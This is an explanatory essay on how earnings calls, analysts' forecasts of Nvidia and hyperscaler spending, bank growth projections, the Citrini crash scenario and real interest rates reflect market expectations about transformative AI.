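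The calls may have begun to change since the study's data ended in December 2025. In the August 2026 results season, Barclays strategists said more managers were describing gains already achieved, according to 龙. The research firm 22V estimated that AI had added about 1.5 percentage points to profit margins. Margins for the S&P 500 had risen from around 14% to nearly 16%. A fall in the 95% in future versions of the St. Louis Fed count would be better evidence of AI's economic effects than any further rise in the number of mentions.

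### The reward for sounding like an AI company

Investors press executives to talk about AI. The consultancy BCG (2026) surveyed more than 500 institutional investors, mostly in the weeks before April 8, 2026. Of these, 77% deliberately evaluated companies' AI strategies and considered it critical for managers to have a clear and compelling story about AI. Only 57% thought companies reported appropriately on AI. BCG benefits from this gap because it advises companies on how to communicate with investors, but investors were already pressing executives about AI before the survey.

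Before ChatGPT existed, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American AI startups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Many thought the term "AI" had no precise meaning, and one called it "just a buzz word". They were annoyed by competitors who used it without doing serious technical work, but admitted using it themselves to impress investors and clients, much as companies added ".com" to their names in the 1990s. The startups were private, so their claims are harder to check than a listed company's.

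*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) identified Chinese listed companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little in it. Over the next four quarters, analysts disagreed more about these companies' earnings and made larger forecasting errors. The companies' productivity later declined. The paper leaves out the tables behind these results, so readers can't judge how large the effects were. The empty talk also may not have caused them, since weak companies may be the most likely to resort to it.

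The SEC has taken action against some of the cruder exaggerations. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still required a person's help. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of the shopping app Nate, accusing him of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand.

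All of these cases were about what a product already did. This kind of enforcement poses little risk to an executive who sincerely but wrongly predicts superintelligence, so it mainly deters false claims that outsiders could eventually have checked anyway.

It is unclear how much of this talk reaches retail investors. Users on StockTwits and the Motley Fool's boards cite data-center spending and praise Jensen Huang's foresight. Both subjects are common on earnings calls, but users could just as easily have picked them up from news reports or each other. A researcher could count how often an unusual phrase from a call appears on forums before and after the call, but no one seems to have published such a study for a phrase about AI.

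### What companies believe about their rivals

Executives may also talk up AI, or buy it, because they fear falling behind. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, describes an experiment on this that the European Central Bank ran in late 2025 with 3,316 companies in 12 EU countries. Each company estimated what share of similar companies had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Half of the companies, chosen at random, then learned the true figures. All of them said how much of their investment over the next 12 months would go to AI.

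Most companies had underestimated their rivals, by an average of 14 percentage points for rivals at home and 7 points for those in the three large economies. Companies that learned the true figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest. The increase came mainly from companies that had underestimated the most.

Companies seemed to consider only domestic rivals when planning their AI investment. For each percentage point a company added to its estimate of the share of domestic rivals investing in AI, it planned to devote an extra 0.57 percentage points of its own investment to AI. Changes in its beliefs about foreign companies had no significant effect. Companies might copy domestic rivals to avoid losing customers to them, or because a similar company's decision suggests that AI is useful in their line of work. Baumann and colleagues found that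 the effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which favors the first explanation, though they consider this evidence only suggestive.

The companies reported plans to spend, and nobody has yet shown that they spent the money. The investment figures they received were accurate and came from a central bank, so they deserve more trust than a rival's boasts. But if boasts have even part of the same effect, one company's exaggeration on its earnings calls could lead others to spend money on AI, and their spending would then seem to confirm the original claim.

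### How far to trust the money

The usual response to doubts about earnings calls is to look at spending instead. As Kalyani told Lichtenberg, "We trust what people do, not what they say." Any company can mention AI without spending anything. Amazon spent $89.9 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2025, primarily on its cloud business, and a company that privately expected little demand for AI would be foolish to spend that much to impress investors. Such spending may not even impress them. In BCG's survey, 37% thought companies were investing too aggressively in AI, and 22% thought they were too cautious.

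This is a good reason to believe that the largest technology companies are sincere, but their executives can still be wrong. Most of the money belongs to shareholders, and an executive may prefer the risk of overspending alongside every competitor to being the only one who missed the boom. The European experiment shows that this pressure can change investment plans even when the only new thing a company has learned is that its rivals are buying the technology.

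The spending also mostly reflects expectations about the next few years. On their calls, Alphabet and Amazon both attributed the spending to demand from cloud customers. Servers last only a few years, so a company can justify buying them if customers will rent them until about 2030, even if AI never gets much better than it is now.

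## What stock analysts forecast about AI and how the forecasts turned out

Stock analysts know less about a company than its executives do, but they publish forecasts more often. Every quarter they estimate revenue, profit and spending for specific periods, and a few months later the company reports the actual figures. Most analysts work for banks and brokers, which give the research to clients who trade through these firms. Funds also employ analysts but keep their forecasts private.

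### From chip sales to a price target

An analyst who covers Nvidia first forecasts revenue by estimating how many AI chips customers will buy and at what price. One method starts from the spending plans of Amazon, Microsoft and other big customers. The analyst then estimates and subtracts each cost to forecast profit. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, for example, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and kept 74.8% of it, or $86.6 billion, after paying to make its products. Operating expenses took another $9.2 billion. After taxes and other items, net income was $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share.

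A price target is what an analyst thinks a share will be worth, usually in a year. Analysts often calculate it by multiplying their forecast of earnings per share by the multiple of earnings they expect investors to pay. If an analyst expects earnings of $12 and a multiple of 25, the target is $300. With a multiple of 30 it is $360, so a target can rise by a fifth without any change in the earnings forecast. In February 2024 Goldman Sachs raised its target for Nvidia from $620 to $800 because its analyst thought demand for AI chips would hold up all year, according to FXStreet (2024).

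Data firms collect the forecasts and publish the average or median as the consensus. They don't all poll the same analysts, and some keep old forecasts for longer. Just before Nvidia's results that month, FXStreet gave a consensus of $91.3 billion for the company's total revenue over the coming year. A few days later, Visible Alpha's *Data Centers, Gaming, and AI* put revenue from data centers alone at nearly $96 billion. That figure had risen by only $4 billion since the results, so the two firms had already disagreed widely before then.

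### Where the explicit forecast stops

Analysts seldom forecast individual years far ahead. A company's guidance, its own published forecast, covers a quarter or a year, and few customers order much further in advance. An analyst who values a company by discounting its future cash might therefore forecast five years one at a time and assume that cash grows at a single rate *g* in every year after that. At a discount rate of *r*, all the cash due after year *n* is worth

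*C*<sub>*n*+1</sub> / (*r* − *g*)

in year *n*, where *C*<sub>*n*+1</sub> is the cash generated in the following year. This is the earlier formula *P* = *D*/*r* with growth added.

Suppose an analyst expects a company to generate $10 of cash per share next year, growing by 20% a year until the fifth year and 4% a year after that. At a 10% discount rate, the first five years are worth $55 per share today and all later years are worth $223, so about 80% of the value depends on the 4% growth rate. If the analyst raises that rate to 5%, the estimated value of a share rises from $278 to $325.

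The formula works only when the growth rate, *g*, is lower than the discount rate, *r*. With 30% growth and a 10% discount rate, the cash would grow faster than discounting shrinks it, and the share would be worth an infinite amount. An analyst who expected transformative AI couldn't just put that growth rate into the formula, but could forecast more years individually or raise the discount rate.

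Published forecasts flatten out quickly. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, roughly quintupled between 2023 and 2026, counting an estimate for this year. The consensus forecast is for spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Some analysts may expect growth to stop then, and others may keep their forecasts flat because they have no information about 2029.

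### Nvidia's revenue

On May 24, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Nvidia (2023) told investors to expect revenue of $11.00 billion in the quarter to July. Constellation Research's *Nvidia data center revenue, outlook strong due to AI infrastructure boom* reported that analysts had expected $7.17 billion. The guidance was 53% higher. Digitimes reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence called such guidance "unheard of in the sector". Revenue came to $13.51 billion, which exceeded even the guidance and was 88% more than analysts had originally expected.

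Analysts raised their forecasts at once, but by far too little. The research firm Morningstar increased its estimate of Nvidia's value by 50% in its note *Nvidia*. It now expected data-center revenue to double from $15 billion to $30 billion by the year ending in January 2025, two years sooner than it had previously forecast. Data-center revenue that year was $115.2 billion (Fortune, 2026), nearly four times the revised forecast.

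The table compares forecasts of Nvidia's data-center revenue, now 93% of its total revenue, with the actual figures. The consensus forecasts come from Visible Alpha, through sources including its *Nvidia (NVDA) Earnings Preview* and articles by its parent company, S&P Global (2025).

| Period | Date of forecast | Consensus | Outcome | Outcome above consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2024 | January 2023 | $5.1 billion | $22.6 billion | 343% |
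| November 2024–January 2025 | January 2024 | $22.2 billion | $35.6 billion | 60% |
| Year to January 2025 | February 2024 | $96 billion | $115.2 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2026 | March 2025 | $188.5 billion | $193.7 billion | 3% |
| Year to January 2027 | March 2026 | $336.7 billion | About $390 billion (estimate) | 16% |

The last row is an estimate because the year isn't over. Data-center revenue was $89 billion in the second quarter, according to Kyal's *Nvidia postQ* (2026), and $107.6 billion in the third. If it makes up the same share of the $130 billion in total revenue that Nvidia expects in the fourth, it will come to $317 billion for those three quarters. The estimate adds the $72.6 billion that analysts expected for the first quarter. Before Nvidia's February 2026 results, analysts had forecast $315.9 billion for all four quarters, according to S&P Global's *Nvidia post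 earnings review* (2026).

All five errors are in the same direction. Analysts made each yearly forecast just after an earnings report, when they had already heard Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter, and the errors would have been larger a few weeks earlier. An error of only 3% is still impressive, but it might have been larger if the US government had not restricted Nvidia's sales to China in April 2025, soon after analysts made that forecast.

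In February 2024, analysts' forecasts of data-center revenue for the year to January 2026 ranged from $95.8 billion to $182.6 billion. Actual revenue was $193.7 billion, according to Sharma in *Investor Outlook*, which was 6% above the highest forecast.

A year later, the most pessimistic analyst expected Nvidia's total revenue to start falling in the year to January 2027, while the most optimistic expected that year's revenue to be triple that of two years earlier, according to S&P Global's *Blackwell progress key to upcoming NVIDIA earnings* (2025). If Nvidia meets its current guidance, its revenue will match or exceed the most optimistic forecast.

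Forecasts for the next quarter are much closer to the actual results, mainly because analysts copy the company's own guidance. Before Nvidia's November 2026 results, 45 analysts expected revenue of $108.73 billion on average, only 0.7% above the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance, according to REX Shares' *Earnings Watch*. Revenue was 6.5% higher than they expected. When revenue exceeds forecasts by a small amount like this, the difference mostly reflects how cautious Nvidia's guidance was.

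Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, above the analyst consensus of $125 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). That quarter includes an extra week (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*), so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%, after growing 20% in the quarter before.

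Analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2028 rose from about $310 billion in August 2025 to $574 billion a year later, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries*. Nvidia then told analysts to expect growth of about 70%, which would mean nearly $700 billion, and in November raised that to 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said that demand was growing even faster but that "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%" (Fortune, 2026). So an analyst could forecast next year's revenue well from the number of chips the factories can make, without any view on what AI will be able to do.

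### The spending of the largest technology companies

Analysts have also underestimated how much Nvidia's customers would spend. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would grow by about 20%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In January 2026, the consensus implied growth of about 31%, judging by figures in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. The table compares these forecasts with Vanguard's figures for actual spending.

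| Year | Growth forecast | Date of forecast | Actual growth | Spending compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% | July 2023 | −3% | 10% lower |
| 2024 | 20% | Start of year | 56% | 30% higher |
| 2025 | 20% | Start of year | 73% | 44% higher |
| 2026 | 31% | January 2026 | 87% (estimate) | 42% higher |

The firms that compile these figures don't all count the same companies, so the forecast errors given here could be off by several percentage points. The 2023 forecast is the least comparable because it comes from an industry research firm and covers cloud companies worldwide (Counterpoint Research, *AI Drives Cloud Player Capex Amid Cautious Overall Spend*, 2023). It still suggests that forecasters don't always guess too low, because it was too high in the last year before the boom showed up in spending. Forecasts for each year after that were too low.

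Company-by-company forecasts were even further off. In August 2025 analysts expected Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to increase their combined spending by about $50 billion in 2026, according to estimates reported by Morningstar. The four are now on course to increase it by about $320 billion.

In December 2025, analysts expected annual growth in capital spending at four companies, including Microsoft, to slow from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026. Growth was 84% in the third quarter of 2026, when the companies spent more than $210 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In October, the top of their combined guidance for the year fell from $745 billion to $740 billion, while the bottom stayed at $720 billion. Microsoft accounted for the decrease, which it blamed on late deliveries from suppliers.

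Goldman Sachs did better than the consensus by comparing AI spending with earlier investment booms as a share of the economy. Its December article concluded that analysts' $527 billion forecast for 2026 could be as much as $200 billion too low. The four companies now expect to spend almost exactly $727 billion, the top of that range. A January note from the bank, reported by Fortune (2026), correctly predicted that spending would beat the consensus again, but it also predicted that growth would begin to slow, and growth sped up.

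The forecast errors for Nvidia and its customers are largely the same error counted twice. When Google, Amazon and Meta announced their capital spending plans for 2026, the combined midpoint was $505 billion, 36% more than analysts had expected. Forecasts of Nvidia's revenue rose by about $90 billion within a week, according to Kindig's *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (2026).

Analysts also use forecasts for Nvidia to project total AI investment. Goldman Sachs did this with its own Nvidia forecasts, assuming that the company receives 75% of all spending on computing. So when one analyst's forecast for Nvidia agrees with another's for data centers, the two may not be independent.

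### Slow to react, at least in the short run

The usual concern in research on analysts is excessive optimism. Banks earn fees from the companies their analysts cover, and executives may be less willing to talk to an analyst who criticizes their company. Some banks also arrange the borrowing that pays for data centers. These conflicts of interest should push forecasts up, so they can't explain why forecasts of AI revenue and spending were too low. For a single quarter, though, executives prefer a low forecast because they like to announce that the company has beaten it.

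Herding, the tendency to stay close to other analysts, fits the record better. An analyst looks worse for being wrong alone than for being wrong alongside 44 others. This helps explain why forecasts clustered narrowly around Nvidia's guidance, but it doesn't explain the forecasts of February 2024, when the highest was almost twice the lowest and still too low.

The best-known bias is in forecasts of growth over several years. In 1996 the economist Rafael La Porta found that the shares with the highest forecasts of long-term earnings growth later earned lower returns than those with the lowest. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), by Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer, found the same pattern in data up to 2015. The tenth of shares with the lowest growth forecasts returned about 15% a year on average, and the tenth with the highest about 3%. The paper argues that analysts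 over-react to good news, because fast growth reminds them of companies like Google and they overestimate how many fast-growing companies will do as well.

Forecasts about AI have so far shown the opposite, under-reaction. The consensus forecast of hyperscalers' spending in 2026 rose from $284 billion in September 2024 to $465 billion in the fall of 2025, $527 billion that December, $667 billion early in 2026 and $794 billion that August. The last figure comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). If analysts had used all the available information each time, nobody could have predicted whether the next revision would be up or down. With even odds of each, four rises in a row would happen one time in 16. Those four rises could be luck, but the same thing had happened to the forecasts for 2025.

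Both biases could be present at once, with analysts reacting too slowly in their one-year forecasts and too strongly in their five-year ones. Nobody can check the five-year forecasts made in 2026 until about 2031. The consensus forecast for spending is flat from 2027 to 2030, which hardly looks like over-reaction, but La Porta and his colleagues studied forecasts of earnings. Also, all the errors since 2024 come from a single boom. An analyst who responds to them by adding 40% to every forecast will do well until the year the boom ends, when the forecasts will be much too high.

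Recognizing that the forecasts were too low didn't guarantee a profit. MBI Deep Dives points out that Nvidia's shares barely beat the S&P 500 in the year when analysts nearly doubled their forecasts, and suggests that the funds that own them doubted the growth would last. In the month to November 17, 2026, which included Huang's resignation, the shares fell more than 36%, even though revenue was about to beat the consensus again.

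### What banks expect AI to do for the economy

Economists at banks also forecast how AI will affect whole countries. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. That is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Its economists estimated how much of the work in each occupation AI could do, and assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs.

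In June 2024 Goldman Sachs published a report titled *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, argued that AI was too expensive for what it could do and wasn't designed to solve the complex problems that would justify the cost. In an interview in the report, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US output by only 0.9% over ten years, while Goldman's own economist Joseph Briggs forecast 6.1%. The report contained opposing views, although people often cite it as a change of mind at Goldman.

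Covello's doubts about demand now look mistaken, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown. It is too early to judge Acemoglu's forecast, which runs until 2034. Official US productivity figures had barely moved by early 2026.

The bank's newer figures are mostly about AI spending. In August 2026 Briggs estimated that AI investment would reach $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. US investment would rise from 1.8% of the country's output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, within the 2–5% range where earlier technology booms peaked. Nine months earlier, UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* had forecast $571 billion of worldwide AI spending for 2026. The two banks count spending differently, but most of a gap this large must come from changed expectations.

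Goldman's longer projection totals $7.6 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2031. Kindig reports that yearly investment rises from $765 billion to $1.64 trillion over that period, or about 16% a year. After 2031, the bank assumes that computing grows at a single rate of 5% a year, the kind of assumption analysts use for companies.

An executive could approve spending on this scale without expecting transformative AI, or any larger economic gain than Goldman forecast in 2023. If the equipment lasts about six years, as Google assumes for its servers, its owners must earn back roughly $1.3 trillion a year to break even. That is less than a fifth of the yearly gain in Goldman's forecast, though companies might not capture that much because competition passes much of the gain on to customers.

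None of these forecasts allows for transformative AI under the stricter definition, which is growth in world output above 30% a year. If output normally grows by 3% a year, a decade at 30% would leave it about ten times as large as otherwise. Even a 1% chance of that would add about 9% to the probability-weighted average of output, more than Goldman's 7%. The bank's forecast therefore describes what its economists think likely if AI resembles earlier technologies. It doesn't show whether they give something more extreme a 1% chance, a 10% chance or none.

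### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026), the essay that alarmed investors in February 2026, starts from an extreme outcome instead. Citrini and the investor Shah ask what would follow if AI optimists were right about the technology and this turned out to be bad for the economy. They call the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" in its opening, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title.

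In the scenario, AI agents become good enough to replace office workers, and companies that lay people off become more profitable. Agents also start to shop on people's behalf, avoiding the fees of payment companies and other middlemen. Laid-off workers spend less, so companies sell less and replace more workers with AI to protect their profits, which reduces spending again. Software companies and homeowners then struggle to repay loans that seemed safe when lenders made them, and the trouble spreads to the financial system. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a 2026 peak of around 8,000, according to the newsletter Baseline Crypto.

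The essay appeared on Sunday, February 22, and drew more than 20 million views on X. Share prices fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". It is hard to claim more than that, because investors had been selling shares in waves over AI for a year, for reasons as different as cheap Chinese competition and fear of a bubble.

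Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, accusing the essay of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Economists' standard objection to such stories is that the money saved on wages doesn't disappear. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earned $100,000 with AI that costs $20,000. The other $80,000 goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices, and the AI supplier spends much of its $20,000 on chips and electricity.

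That objection weakens the scenario without ruling it out. If the worker spent 90% of their pay, and shareholders receive the whole $80,000 but spend only 40% of it, total spending falls from $90,000 to at most $52,000. Whether the economy shrinks depends on whether other spending makes up the difference. Companies could invest more, as they are already doing on an enormous scale, and central banks could cut interest rates. Both take time, so the speed of the change matters most. Early in the Industrial Revolution, during what historians call Engels' pause, British wages stagnated for decades, but demand didn't collapse and output kept growing.

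A crash as deep as the one in the essay could also slow the spiral of companies replacing workers, because it would cut off much of the money that companies need to buy more AI and that AI developers need from investors to build data centers. The technology already in use would keep working, though, and a company short of cash might be especially eager to replace staff with it.

By December 2026, the scenario's optimistic opening looks roughly right. AI spending has far exceeded forecasts, and corporate profit margins have risen. But that opening was close to what mainstream analysts expected. In January, Goldman forecast that the S&P 500 would end the year at 7,600, only 5% below the index's peak in the scenario.

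The collapse in demand that sets the scenario apart has not begun. Hardly any fund managers polled in November expected a recession, and the market's fall that month was small compared with the scenario's 38% drop. The scenario has another year and a half to run, and unlike most forum posts about AI, it includes a figure that anyone can check, the US unemployment rate in June 2028.

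## What interest rates should do if investors expect transformative AI

Bond prices, unlike a bank's growth forecast, should reflect even outcomes that investors consider unlikely, because anyone who lends money for 30 years bears the risk of everything that could happen in that time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term interest rates would be much higher than they are.

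They first made the argument in their January 2023 essay and turned it into a paper that November. By December 2024 they had retitled it *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and Andrews and Farboodi date the newest version to June 2026. All the versions are about real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. If a bond yields 5% and investors expect 2% inflation, its real yield is about 3%. The US government also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is already a real rate, so there is no need to estimate expected inflation.

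### Why people would save less

Suppose you earn $50,000 this year and know that you will earn $500,000 next year. Saving $5,000 now would mean going without things you need so that you could buy things you would hardly notice later, so you would rather borrow than save. If most people were in this position, many would want loans but there would be few savings to lend, and interest rates would rise until enough people chose to save.

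Fear of extinction should also raise real interest rates. In an example from the essay, people think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct within a year. Someone who lends $10 at zero interest would then get back only $5 on average. To break even, the lender has to ask for $20, an interest rate of 100%. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, while share prices could rise or fall.

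Companies would push rates up too, by borrowing more if AI made investment more profitable. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave both reasons in a 2026 speech quoted in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Barr had already raised his estimate of the long-run real rate slightly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation by letting the economy produce more, which would allow lower rates for some time.

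### The formula

The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the yearly real interest rate and *ρ* is impatience, the rate at which people discount future spending just because it comes later. The yearly risk of extinction is *δ*, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The last term, *γ*, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If *γ* is 2, the value falls to a quarter. (The essay writes *σ* instead of *γ* and includes extinction risk in *ρ*.)

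The formula comes from asking what a promise of one dollar in *T* years is worth today. Impatience reduces its value by a factor of *e*<sup>−*ρT*</sup>, and the chance that nobody will be alive to spend it reduces it by *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>. Growth multiplies consumption by *e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, which reduces the value of an extra dollar by *e*<sup>−*γgT*</sup>. Multiplying the three factors gives the price:

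*P* = *e*<sup>−(*ρ* + *δ* + *γg*)*T*</sup>

A bond with a yield of *r* costs *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>, so *r* must equal the sum in the brackets.

With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in the essay's data never went above 5%.

### What a 10% chance does to a 30-year bond

Suppose investors are certain that growth will stay at 2% for 15 years and then jump to 30%. Average growth over 30 years would be 16%, so the 30-year real rate would be 17%.

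An investor who gives the jump only a 10% chance has to value the bond under both possibilities. Without the jump, consumption in 30 years will be 1.8 times today's, and a promise of $100 is worth $40.66 now. With it, consumption will be about 120 times today's, and another $100 will matter so little that the promise is worth only 61 cents. The price is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

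0.9 × $40.66 + 0.1 × $0.61 = $36.65

A bond that costs $36.65 and pays $100 in 30 years yields 3.35%.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 15 | Price today of $100 due in 30 years | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $36.65 | 3.35% |
| 50% | $20.63 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.61 | 10.3% |
| 100% | $0.61 | 17.0% |

The buyer pays a single price that has to cover both possibilities. However fast the growth, a 10% chance of it can lower that price by at most 10%, which over 30 years adds only about a third of a percentage point a year to the yield. Averaging the yields instead would overstate the effect, giving 4.4% for a 10% chance. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the price by almost the same amount, because the promise would then be worth nothing instead of 61 cents.

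The essay's own model spreads the possible arrival of transformative AI over many years, using Cotra's forecasts, and assumes a 15% chance that the AI will be unaligned. It gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never comes. Raising the chance of unaligned AI from zero to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The timeline matters much more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
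|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The bottom two increases are much larger than the 2.3 points that a 50% chance produced in the simpler example, because the model keeps the yearly chance constant after the date shown. A 50% chance by 2032 becomes about 88% by 2052, and a 50% chance by 2027 becomes about 98%. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain within 30 years, but weak evidence that they don't give it a 10% chance.

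### Comparing the formula with today's yields

When the essay appeared, real rates were very low. The US 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero that March. In the autumn of 2021, the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Anyone who holds that bond until it matures will lose about 70% of their purchasing power. It would be strange for investors to accept that loss if they expected AI to make them rich or kill them by then. But some buyers, such as pension funds, need protection against inflation almost regardless of its price.

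Yields have risen a great deal since. The 30-year real yield in the US reached 3.02% on August 20, 2026, according to Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, and was about 2.95% on September 24. The ordinary 30-year yield was 5.295% on November 23, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If investors still expected inflation of about 2.24%, the rate implied by bond prices in August, the real yield was still near 3%. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and 2.95% four days later, according to Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*.

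These yields match the 3% that the formula gives for steady 2% growth and no transformative AI, but the formula isn't accurate enough for the match to mean much. At the end of 2022, the essay's model gave 2.8% without transformative AI, when the actual yield was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attributed the gap to factors the model leaves out and relied on how much AI would change the rate rather than on the rate's level.

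To use that difference, an analyst has to know what the real rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI, but analysts can't observe that rate. The table shows how much the answer depends on it, using the earlier example of a jump in growth after year 15.

| Assumed 30-year real rate without transformative AI | Chance of the jump that would explain a yield of 2.95% |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | None |
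| 2.5% | 13% |
| 1.6% (the yield at the end of 2022) | 34% |
| 0.7% (the average yield in 2022) | 50% |

The bottom row holds only if AI explains the entire increase since 2022, which is hard to believe. A 90% chance would require the rate without AI to be about −4.3%, far below even the rate on the British bond.

Ten-year bonds are a better test of short timelines because the loss is spread over fewer years. A 50% chance that growth will jump to 30% after five years would raise a 10-year real yield from 3% to 7.7%. Even a 10% chance would raise it to 3.8%. The actual yield of 2.95% is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that explosive growth will begin in the early 2030s.

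Halperin's claims have become more modest. In 2023 he and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI as soon as Cotra did. In his March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, when the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, he said only that market prices did not reflect strong confidence in growth near 30% in the next five, ten or perhaps even 20 years. He also said that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. By the formula, a 50% chance of 5% growth instead of 2% for the whole 30 years would add only 1.2 percentage points to the yield, less than the yield has risen since the end of 2022.

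### Growth and interest rates in the past

The argument also depends on whether real rates follow growth in practice. Several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship. Chow and colleagues think most of this research measured real rates badly, by taking the yield on ordinary bonds and subtracting a statistical estimate of expected inflation. Some of the studies also looked at short-term rates, which can themselves affect growth because a central bank slows the economy when it raises them.

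Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada with each country's economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The British data go back to 1985. A real interest rate one percentage point higher was followed by growth roughly one point a year faster. By that relationship, the US 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year, and today's 2.95% implies about 4%, close to the peak of the late-1990s boom.

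The essay warns against taking these predictions seriously. The data cover only four countries, whose economies tend to rise and fall together, and the periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on the graph. The relationship was also positive in a second comparison, which covered 39 countries since 1954. That evidence is weaker because neither bond yields nor growth were adjusted for inflation, which raises both.

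The paper goes further by using professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries over about 30 years. It also tests whether growth forecasts and real rates change together, and whether rates respond to bursts of valuable patents, which give investors a reason to expect faster growth. Both tests supported the link between expected growth and real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the newest version finds that medium-term real rates are higher in places and periods with higher expected growth, and also where growth turns out to be higher.

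These data include nothing close to growth of 30% a year, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond them. There is even less evidence on the effect of extinction risk. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings suggest that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but neither shows how a shared fear of extinction would affect interest rates. A disaster that people expected to survive might even lower rates, because they would save to prepare for it.

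### Whether anyone is betting on it

A commenter on the essay objected that traders weren't thinking about AI timelines, so bond prices couldn't reflect their views on the subject. Markets are good at pricing companies because traders who judge companies well make money and then have more to invest. Nobody has yet earned a fortune by being right about when transformative AI arrives, so this process has had no chance to work on AI timelines.

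One reply is that this only restates the claim that the market is inefficient, which would leave a lot of money to be made. The essay estimates that a rise of three percentage points in long-term rates would shift about $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. Chow and colleagues also cite the historical link between interest rates and growth as evidence that bond investors think about the distant future. But traders have had decades of practice with ordinary growth.

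The objection has weakened since 2023, because bond investors now discuss AI openly. In June 2026 a Reuters columnist described a growing consensus that AI investment and productivity would raise the long-run real rate. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, argues that AI might lower the rate instead. But asking whether AI will add something to ordinary growth is very different from asking whether the economy will grow by 30% a year.

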